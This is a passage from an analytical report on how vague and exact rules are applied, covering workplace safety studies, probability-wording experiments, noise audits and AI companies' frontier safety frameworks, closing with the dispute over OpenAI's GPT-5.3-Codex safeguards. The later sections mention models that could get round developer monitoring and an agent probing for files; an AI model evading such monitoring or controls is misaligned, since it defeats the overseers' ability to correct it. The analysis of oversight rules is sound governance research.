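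Most often, though, workers thought the rule was wrong for the job. One repairman objected to spending half an hour collecting forms and equipment for two or three minutes of welding when there was already a fire hose there. Supervisors usually opposed such exceptions, but some made them for themselves. A shipping supervisor always told his staff to turn off the gas before working on the fuel system, but he sometimes left it on when he did the work himself because he figured he had twenty minutes before the gas came back.

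Mascini concludes that only people like the repairman with the two bolts are clearly to blame, because nothing prevented them from complying. The inspector would have had to defy his superiors to comply, and workers who think a rule is useless are sometimes right. None of these rules was vaguely worded, but the inspector did face conflicting goals. The factory's official policy was that production should not undermine safety, yet his supervisors ordered him to put production first when it was in trouble.

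The road workers' worst injuries from rule-breaking may also have come from breaking an exact rule, the legal daily limits on exposure to vibrating tools. Workers exceeded these limits partly because the harm appears slowly. One foreman developed vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition, after using a chainsaw for too many hours to bring a tree-clearing contract back on schedule. He knew the limits, and nobody told him to break them. He told Iszatt-White that the numbers "just didn't add up". His managers knew that the site had only one chainsaw operator, but they praised him for catching up.

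Other rules were clear but impossible to follow properly. At the water utility, crews had to inspect their vehicles before every shift. One operator said a thorough inspection of the truck, trailer and excavator could take a two-person crew two hours. Crews also lacked the skill for some checks, and had to look for dirt on the excavator at depots with nowhere to wash it. They went through the list but gave less attention to the hard items.

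*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) drew on Tucker's observations of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. According to a Psych Safety summary with the same title, the observations included 194 failures in the hospitals' processes. Of these, 86% were problems such as missing information, broken equipment or two patients needing the nurse at once, and the rest were errors. Clearer rules might have helped with some of the missing information, but not with the broken equipment.

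People who break a clear rule under pressure may still take the blame. At the coke factory, workers risked ridicule if they refused an improper order, and would probably be held responsible if they obeyed it and something went wrong. McDermott, Henne and Hayes (2018), in *Shifting Risk to the Frontline*, found a similar pattern among Australian contract workers, both civil contractors who work around hazardous infrastructure and athletes subject to anti-doping rules. From 57 interviews, observation and a review of media coverage, they concluded that others widely saw bad outcomes as the workers' own responsibility. They attribute this more to contracts and unequal power than to unclear wording. An AI company that hired outside contractors to test models or review accounts could shift blame to them in the same way, however well it wrote their instructions.

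So a better definition of "significant" would have solved only part of the engineer's problem. She would still have had a meeting at ten.

### Why water crews found it easy to stop

Stopping work was routine at the water utility. Crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days the researcher observed, and operators who worked alone handed over at least part of nearly half of their jobs to another crew. Yet employers in dangerous industries often train staff to speak up and give them formal authority to stop unsafe work because they assume that stopping is hard.

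Operators stopped jobs because another crew had better equipment or more people, because the job would outlast the shift, or because a repair would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. They didn't think of these as safety decisions. New operators swapped rules of thumb about which jobs to hand back. The office that assigned the jobs expected crews to return some of them and didn't ask crews to justify returning them. Operators also knew that colleagues had stopped because of fatigue and that nobody had punished them.

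The researcher saw only one job stopped because of a checklist requirement. An operator found that a leak was inside a railway corridor, and he rang the office and his supervisor to say that he needed a rail observer. He knew the rule and didn't open the checklist. Stopping could improve the conditions for that job. Crews never stopped work over requirements they considered impossible, because the next crew would have arrived with the same tools and the same problem.

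Crews carried on for several reasons. If they had already dug a hole, leaving it open would endanger the public, and filling it in would waste the work of digging it. They were also reluctant to leave customers without water, and they kept going when a job was urgent and no other crew was free.

Havinga and colleagues recommend that employers give workers other ways to get a job done, such as specialist teams who can take it over. This seems right for the utility, but it was a single organisation, and most of the jobs it handed over could wait. An AI company could similarly give engineers a place to send doubtful log entries, where someone would handle them as ordinary work. The engineer could then have passed the entry on without having to call it "significant".

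### Safer work and hidden problems

Some departures from procedure made work safer. One operator filmed at the petrochemical plant wanted to inspect the bottom of a rail car before filling it, because any dirt or old product found later would already have contaminated the load. Mascini cites a study of electricians on high-voltage pylons who left off some of their protective equipment. The equipment blocked their view and slowed them down when something went wrong, but their managers called them foolhardy for not wearing it.

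Iszatt-White watched two men repairing potholes who had to improvise without breaking any obvious rule. The road was too narrow to put cones around their truck, so they relied on its hazard lights. One man cut the tarmac with a saw and wore ear defenders, so he couldn't hear the traffic. The other watched the road and pulled him aside by the arm when a lorry came.

Researchers at Loughborough University saw a similar mixture of rules and improvisation in healthcare, construction and logistics, where an ethnographer spent 25 days in each organisation. *The fog of work*, by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, reports that adapting rules did not necessarily compromise safety. One of its examples is less reassuring, though the behaviour may often be sensible. Workers with something heavy to lift asked for help if a colleague was close by, but not if the colleague was busy or some distance away, even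 though the object was just as heavy.

Other workarounds solved the immediate problem but not its cause. When security tags fell off newborn babies' ankles, nurses repeatedly searched the nursery for them. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies* reports that only 7% of responses in this line of research went beyond a quick fix, and even then the nurses only told somebody about the problem. The hospital changed something to prevent a recurrence in just one instance. The article blames lack of time and a culture that valued self-sufficiency, and adds that nurses who reported small failures risked being seen as complainers. Experienced nurses were especially good at quick fixes, according to the Harvard Gazette, so their skill protected patients but also hid the faults from managers.

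A workaround can solve an immediate problem but leave its cause in place. A nurse who phones the doctor about an unclear prescription protects that patient, but unless she also tells somebody who can change how doctors write prescriptions, another nurse will have to make the same call. Road workers estimated their vibration exposure at the end of the day, which let them finish jobs that exposure limits would have interrupted. Managers ignored the practice, so they never had to reorganise the work to fit the limits.

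The Dutch squadron had developed an informal routine for getting around the conflict in 22 of the 33 situations. Twelve of these routines broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the squadron could not see seven of those twelve. The researchers judged that four routines improved safety and four slightly increased risk, and that three of the riskier ones involved a breach. The squadron had tested only one of the 22 for new risks. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues blame the air force's insistence on strict compliance for keeping useful routines hidden along with risky ones.

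Gill reviewed 254 publications in *Rule Breaking in Organizations* and argues that whether rule-breaking is constructive or destructive often depends on who is judging. He adds that researchers have rarely examined how rule-breaking affects organisations or their members. Most of the evidence that workarounds are safe therefore comes from the people who use them, or from researchers who saw nothing go wrong.

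### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It broke apart because the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, failed in cold weather. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch until then. Their evidence was thin. Hot gas had leaked past seals on that coldest flight, but also on a warm one, and no shuttle had flown in weather nearly as cold as that forecast for the morning. NASA managers challenged the data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

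According to Mascini's summary of her book on the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that people's conformity to the prevailing culture led to the disaster. They insisted on scientific proof for too long, so they didn't take seriously a vague suggestion that low temperatures were harming the seals. Vaughan rejected the usual explanation that managers had broken crucial safety rules in pursuit of profit.

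On this account, the warning was vague, while the demand for proof was fairly strict. A clear rule about evidence can do as much damage as an unclear one if it requires proof that nobody could yet have. In terms of the reviewer model, the engineers' score was worrying but still below the threshold for stopping. That threshold looks much too high, since a false alarm meant a delay and a miss could mean seven deaths. NASA would have replied that complex rockets produce many worries, most of which come to nothing, and that it might never fly if it postponed a launch for every unproven one.

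Vaughan is also known for the phrase "normalization of deviance", which Iszatt-White explains as routine rule violations becoming an accepted part of an organisation's practice. This can be reconciled with the finding that people conformed if engineers follow every procedure for accepting a risk but accept a little more risk each time. When a seal comes back damaged from a successful flight, the next damaged seal looks like an acceptable risk. In Snook's practical drift, by contrast, each unit trimmed the written rules.

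The burden of proof also matters. If an AI company's safety committee would delay a release only on proof that the model is dangerous, a tester with a bad feeling and two odd results would be in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers. The same two results might be enough to delay the release if the committee required proof that the model is safe.

### Access, hindsight and comparison

The workplaces in these studies were not typical, because researchers needed permission to study them. The coke factory volunteered because its accident rate had stayed above average despite heavy spending on safety. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues chose their squadron because they thought it was good at improvising, and eight of the nine hospitals had reputations for excellent nursing. The road company used its involvement in the research to promote itself as a safe contractor. A study of an ordinary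 workplace might find either more or less rule-breaking.

People also behave differently in front of an observer. On motorways and big construction sites, a safety officer or supervisor had to accompany Iszatt-White at all times. Workers apologised to her for swearing, and she suspected they sometimes told her what they thought they ought to say. The petrochemical operators knew they were on camera, so they may have departed from procedure less than usual. In interviews, people may hide their own violations or exaggerate them to make a good story.

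Hindsight distorts the study of disasters. Investigators who know that a launch ended in an explosion can easily pick out the warning that mattered, but beforehand it was one of many. Vaughan tried to avoid this by relying mainly on documents written before the accident. Mascini points out that researchers who study unusually safe organisations, such as American aircraft carriers, know that nothing terrible happened and tend to credit whatever the organisation was doing for its safety. Some military nuclear organisations have also avoided major accidents without all the features that are supposed to explain the carriers' record.

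None of the studies compared similar groups working under a vague and an exact version of the same rule. McDermott and colleagues compared two groups, but both worked under contract, so the comparison can't show whether permanent employees would have been blamed less. Iszatt-White found that the road contracts with the fewest accidents were ones where workers helped to solve safety problems and managers acted quickly on their suggestions, but those contracts may also have had better managers or quieter roads. The field studies are good evidence that people work around clear rules as well as vague ones, but they can't show how much safer any of these workplaces would have been if the rules had been worded differently.

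## What experiments show about people applying vague wording

Experimenters, unlike the field researchers, can compare vague and exact wording directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same text with one phrase changed. They have often used probability words such as "likely", because they can compare each person's reading with the number the writer meant.

### How people read "very likely"

Visual Capitalist recounts that the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked policymakers what they took "serious possibility" to mean in a 1951 estimate of the likelihood of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Some thought it meant a 20% chance and others 80%.

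The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, tried to prevent such confusion with a table of definitions. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the words as defined. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the IPCC meant in each. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the table, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each probability term.

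When the text had no numbers, 53% of the volunteers' best guesses fell outside the official range. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Printing numbers beside the words reduced the share of guesses outside the range, but only to 41%. People mostly erred towards the middle of the scale. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them, both well above the 10% limit.

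The result holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words helped. The definitions were partly at fault. Budescu's team derived new ranges from how Americans ordinarily use the four words, and these matched about 40% of Australian and British readings, compared with 26% for the official ranges. A company that defines "significant" in a way its staff would never use the word can expect them to return to the ordinary meaning.

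Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tried more ways of presenting the numbers. They gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports, and randomly assigned each person to one of four formats. They measured how much the range each person took a phrase to mean overlapped with the official range. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

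Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure gives people lower scores for being precise. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% scores 60%, although that range lies wholly within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin recalculated the results using the share of each person's range that fell inside the official one.

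| Where readers could find the numbers | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best guess inside official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| In a table, one click away | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The brackets worked best by a wide margin on both measures. The table and the pop-up helped much less, partly because fewer than half of the people who had them ever used them. Those who opened the table looked at it for an average of two of the eight sentences. If a reporting policy defines "significant" only in an appendix, many staff will probably apply the word without checking the definition.

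Two phrases can also convey the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" it would be effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same probability. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains that such phrases draw attention either to the possibility that something will happen or to the possibility that it won't. An engineer who writes that there is "some possibility" an agent was probing for files may therefore get a quicker response than one who writes that this is "quite uncertain".

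### Words that trigger a duty

In the engineer's policy, though, "significant" marks the point at which she has to act, not a probability. A closer parallel is "reasonable suspicion", the point at which American doctors must report possible child abuse. German law uses a similar phrase, roughly "weighty evidence", but doesn't oblige doctors to report. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared the answers of 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania and 1,581 in Germany. When asked how probable abuse had to be, the Americans most often said 50%, the answer of a quarter of them, while the most common German answer was 80%, given by a fifth. Answers varied more within each country than between the two.

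Many doctors also contradicted themselves. When asked how high abuse would have to rank among the possible explanations for an injury before they reported it, most accepted a place between second and fifth. Yet most also required a probability of at least 50%, which would put abuse first because no other explanation could be more probable. The same doctor could therefore report a child or not, depending on whether they thought about rank or probability. Only 9% of the German doctors replied, and nobody judged an actual injury, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a low response rate doesn't explain why one person would give two incompatible answers.

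People also interpret "imminent" differently. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, Williams, Kloess and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who worked for three British helplines and counselling services, and found no firm consensus on what makes a suicide risk "imminent". The interviewees typically looked for a plan with a time attached. Some went by how badly callers had injured themselves, and one asked callers to rate their intention from 1 to 10.

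Some staff also took their time over the decision because emergency procedures could lose them the caller's trust. People who dislike what a threshold triggers may want more evidence before they agree that a case has reached it, which is a different problem from misreading a word. A definition would not necessarily solve this problem, and thirteen interviews are too few to show how common it is.

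### How to run a noise audit

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. A noise audit repeats this on purpose by having several people judge the same case separately and measuring how much their judgments differ.

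*How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article on the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes the best-known audit, which took place at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters who priced the same policy and 43% between adjusters who valued the same claim. Collins, who blogs about decision-making, explains that the percentage is the gap between two judgments divided by their average. At 55%, one underwriter might quote $1,000 and another $1,760. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives from various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

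An AI company could audit its account reviewers in much the same way. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* outlines the book's procedure, and the following steps adapt it.

1. Put together a small team with experts in the work, a project manager, and a senior sponsor who is accountable for the quality of the decisions.
2. Have the experts pick about 20 past cases, including some hard ones, and present them just as reviewers normally see them.
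3. Ask managers to write down how much disagreement they expect. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that the result is about what they thought.
4. Have every reviewer judge every case alone, and record both a decision and a score.
5. Compare every pair of reviewers. For scores, use the percentage above. For decisions, count the pairs that disagree. If six of ten reviewers would close an account and four would not, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 53%.
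6. Bring back a few of the cases in disguise some weeks later, to see whether reviewers agree with themselves.

The scores also show what kind of noise the company has. Suppose three reviewers rate three cases from 0 to 100 for danger.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Reviewer 2 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Reviewer 3 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
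| Average | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

Reviewer 1 is the most lenient on average and Reviewer 3 the strictest. Differences between reviewers' averages are called level noise. The earlier model of three reviewers with different thresholds had only this kind. The company could remove level noise here by adding 10 points to all of Reviewer 1's scores and subtracting 10 from Reviewer 3's. But Reviewer 1, who is usually lenient, takes case A more seriously than Reviewer 2 does. Such reactions to particular cases are called pattern noise, and adjusting the averages won't remove them. In this example, the variance between reviewers on the same case averages 133, half from level noise and half from pattern noise. The company can use the disguised repeats to measure how much of the pattern noise comes from temporary conditions, such as tiredness at the end of a shift.

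Courts seem to have a lot of pattern noise. A researcher at BI Norwegian Business School (2026) studied panels on which several judges decide the same case. In up to half of the cases where they disagreed, the judges' positions did not match their reputations for strictness, and often the most lenient judge wanted the tougher sentence. So a company can't predict how a reviewer will treat a strange new case just from knowing that the reviewer is strict.

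Malmgren and Dahl (2025), in *Judgements about loyalty*, audited 58 people who judged the loyalty of candidates for security-sensitive roles in Sweden. These assessors disagreed with each other more about candidates with connections to Brazil or Thailand, and also rated them less loyal, so noise and bias occurred together. They judged fewer than half of the candidates' foreign connections to be relevant, contrary to official guidance. More guidance would not necessarily have changed this, since they were already departing from the existing guidance.

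An audit alone doesn't show whether vague wording caused the disagreement, because two underwriters may read the guidelines identically and still disagree about how often warehouses burn down. A company could measure the effect of the wording by giving a random half of its reviewers a more exact version of the rule and having both groups judge the same cases. Including some cases with known outcomes would also show which group was right more often.

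### Vagueness as an excuse

People may disagree honestly, but they may also use uncertainty to do what suits them. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this with a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money the player and a stranger receive. In the basic version, the player could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the equal split.

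In another version, the player still got $6 or $5 but didn't know whether taking the $6 would leave the stranger with $1 or $5. Players could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. Among players whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the basic version, only about 38% chose the equal split. The researchers used the term "moral wiggle room" for the leeway that uncertainty gives people to be selfish.

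The groups had only a few dozen players, but Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment to test its robustness and again found that players exploited their ignorance. According to *What's moral wiggle room*, more than 1,800 papers had used the term "moral wiggle room" by June 2024, and the version that has received the most attention is the option to avoid information.

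However, these players knew what fairness required, so they weren't dealing with a vague rule. They avoided finding out whether it applied. The engineer did something similar if she closed the log without checking what else the agent had tried to open, though checking would have taken her longer than the single click the players needed.

Experiments on rule-following are closer to her situation. When following a rule cost participants money, an ambiguous rule reduced compliance about as much as seeing someone else bend the rule, and combining the two had no greater effect. Many people apparently comply until they have a single excuse not to. Ambiguity also made people disapprove less of rule-bending, which would make it easier for a team to settle on a convenient reading of the rule.

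A clear duty may remove some of the excuse that vague wording gives people. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) added legal norms to a dictator game. The project's summary, UniDistance Suisse's *Normen als Verpflichtungen*, reports that people searched less for self-serving information when there was a legal norm, whatever it required. Compliance was high even when the norm required selfishness. Staff at an AI company may likewise follow a clearly stated duty to report without much enforcement. But they may be just as obedient to a clear rule that sets the threshold for reporting too high.

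In *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) found that exact rules and vague standards differed in their effects on compliance only when people had information about social norms. If this carries over to workplaces, a company that rewrites a policy without looking at what the team treats as normal may not see much change.

### Vagueness as a reason for caution

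Vague rules can also make people more careful than the rule-writer wanted. Feldman and Smith describe the usual economic argument that people who dislike risk will stay further from the line if they can't tell where it is, and that people looking for a loophole will have trouble finding one. Feldman and Smith challenge this argument's assumptions about behaviour.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee, whose work on accident law Feldman and Lifshitz (2011), in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, cite, showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can push people either way. A made-up example shows why. An inspector chooses how many hours to spend checking a machine, and if a court later finds that she checked too little, the penalty costs her as much as 20 hours of work. Her total expected cost is

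hours of checking + 20 × the probability that the court demands more hours.

If she knows that the court will demand exactly 10 hours, she checks for 10. If the court's demand instead follows a bell curve around 10 hours with a standard deviation of one hour, her cheapest choice is about 12 hours, because two extra hours remove nearly all the risk. With a standard deviation of four hours, it is 14.7. With seven, extra checking protects her so little that her cheapest choice is not to check at all. Vagueness therefore makes her overcautious until it is so extreme that she gives up. Experimenters who varied the uncertainty of a legal standard in the laboratory found a U-shaped effect, so care did not steadily rise or fall as the standard became vaguer.

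For the inspector, caution always means more checking, but for the engineer it could mean reporting or keeping quiet, depending on whether her managers punish missed anomalies or complain about false alarms. In the Dutch air force squadron, caution about unclear rules meant holding back. The German paediatricians, who had no duty to report, may be another example, since they set higher thresholds than the Americans. Berthold and colleagues suggest this explanation, but the surveys were about 15 years apart and used different legal phrases.

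### Experts, stakes and colleagues

Professionals often handle vague words no better than the amateurs who made up most of the participants in the probability and dictator experiments. *A Study of Uncertainty Expressions in Australian Accounting and Auditing Standards* (Patel, Warnakulasuriya and Psaros, 2003) found that auditors varied considerably in how they interpreted phrases from their own standards, such as "reasonable assurance". Wintle and colleagues cite research finding that weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, vary as much as other people when the context changes. Training staff in a vocabulary may therefore not keep their interpretations consistent in unfamiliar cases, which are the ones that matter most at an AI company.

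Low stakes don't explain all the disagreement either. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett examined a Polish exam in which 232 candidates for judgeships had six and a half hours to read the same court file of more than 100 pages and sentence the defendant, giving written reasons. The result affected their careers, yet some gave the defendant a small fine and others a long prison term. In a comment published by the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, Uhl says that judges can be the harshest in their district without knowing it, because they assume everyone else sentences the same way. The candidates were new to the job, but experience might not correct them if they never saw how colleagues would have sentenced the same defendant.

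Experimenters usually keep participants apart, whereas staff at work can often ask someone, as the hospital nurses did. An audit that tests reviewers in isolation may therefore exaggerate how much their decisions normally differ. The results may be more realistic for on-call staff at night, who have fewer people to ask. Colleagues can also pass on mistakes, as the engineer did.

Experiments also don't test whether people notice what they need to judge. Participants know which sentence to judge and have time to judge it. The engineer had to pick one refused attempt out of a night's log before the meaning of "significant" could matter.

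## What AI companies' written safety frameworks leave to judgment

AI companies use wording similar to the engineer's hypothetical reporting policy in documents that govern much larger decisions. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI writes that its finding on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It won't deploy a model unless the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", and it escalates possible safety incidents "as appropriate". OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable risk and no list of incidents that call for escalation.

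OpenAI describes tiers of dangerous capability, runs automated tests before release, and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. Low scores can help rule out a tier, but high scores are not conclusive, so staff also consider other evidence, such as the work of expert red-teamers and any weaknesses in the tests. Judgment therefore matters most for the most capable models. Staff also have little to judge some risks against, because OpenAI has written no tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations, and calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory".

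### Terms, owners and competing goals

OpenAI's older document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a higher bar for the gravest risks. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A risk of 500 deaths in one incident would count under the newer framework but not under the older one.

Anthropic has tried to put numbers on one of its thresholds, which concerns AI that automates AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the speed of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain in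 one year would be 81-fold, as much as in two normal years.

Even so, somebody at Anthropic has to decide whether the company "expects" such a doubling, and whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of it. Anthropic has also revised the definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April it responded to readers who had noticed that the wording could mean doubling either AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In July it ruled out cases where AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise slow down. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

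Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the least clear about who owns risk decisions. The company may skip its usual capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the risk acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team, criticizes the governance section for leaving out who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when teams disagree.

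Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model may be approaching a dangerous level. If a model reaches one but staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant, they may change the threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but to an outsider it would look much like the gradual drift in reviewers' thresholds described in the error model.

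All three companies' frameworks take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind considers whether rival models are equally capable and poorly protected, since its own release would then add less risk. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. It now says it can't commit alone to what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. At each company, someone may have to judge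 a rival's models and safeguards with much less information than they have about their own company's.

| Clause | Open wording | Who decides | Are reasons recorded? | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: whether a model has crossed a threshold | "holistic judgment" | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | Yes, with details published at release | Optional |
| OpenAI: what to do about a possible incident | "as appropriate" | Response teams, once somebody has raised it | Investigation, with a retrospective "if needed" | Authorities hear of it if OpenAI finds that it must report it |
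| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment in models with High cyber capability | "large-scale internal deployment", and whether autonomy is also necessary | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | Yes, and staff can ask for a summary | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and a good tester is available |
| Anthropic: whether AI has automated AI research | "plausible", "expect" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, in a public risk report with redactions | Required if the threshold is crossed and the public report leaves out too much, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
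| Google DeepMind: whether the remaining risk is tolerable | "acceptable level" | Not named in the risk process | Yes, in a safety case for the higher thresholds | "As needed" |

Anthropic's outside check is the firmest of these. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each trigger the condition about redactions by judging that a reader of the public version couldn't assess the conclusions. But the automatic requirement also depends on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed the threshold it finds hard to define. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

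### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software as an agent. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, says this was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

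GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one of them, a set of simulated networks, it solved 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But Irregular, an outside security company, ran a separate test of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability but couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

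The rating made another clause important. For each capability threshold, the Preparedness Framework has a table with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. At High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, meaning protection against a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. It sets no further condition. But the risk column describes a model that could get round OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

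OpenAI did not claim to have the required safeguards in place. It had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

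The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

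OpenAI's reading is defensible. The safeguards address a risk that, as described, requires autonomy. The framework's other relevant clause also supports this reading. It requires a misalignment report for models that are High in *any* category, but it appears in the row on long-range autonomy. If autonomy didn't matter, earlier models that OpenAI treated as High in biology would have needed such a report too.

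Still, the plain wording favours the Midas Project. The framework attached three requirements to High cyber capability, none of them conditional on autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's commentary on the 2025 text, also took cybersecurity to be the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, though this doesn't settle whether the reader thought autonomy was necessary as well. The two courts in the chicken coop case disagreed in a similar way about wording and purpose, but neither had written the law or had a stake in the coop, whereas OpenAI wrote and interpreted its own rule and had a model to release.

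Under its reading, OpenAI also had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for this, so it used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

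OpenAI reported some evidence to the contrary in the same system card. It wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. These observations don't prove that the model could have run a severe attack by itself, but they make it hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled this out.

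OpenAI treated a doubtful case as dangerous when assessing cyber capability, but as safe when assessing autonomy, because it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability. Its treatment of autonomy seems the weakest part of its position. OpenAI could answer that autonomy was only a research category with no threshold yet, and that its monitoring suggested a low tendency to misbehave. But the outcome depended largely on whether OpenAI required proof of danger or proof of safety, as it had for the decision-makers the evening before the Challenger launch, and the framework's text left that choice open.

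The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed. In July, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI had promised to make its meaning explicit in later versions of the Preparedness Framework, but the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI now designates as its framework under the Californian act, has no equivalent clause. There, OpenAI promises safeguards suited to a model's capability "as appropriate", so a similar complaint might be harder to bring.

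In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level above High, in a forthcoming model called Astra. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not announce a general halt, but it paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements and introduced monitors that can trigger a security response.

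Whether this followed the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, and whether the new controls met a Critical standard. OpenAI addressed neither point in the announcement. To its credit, it published the finding the day after reaching it.

### What the law adds

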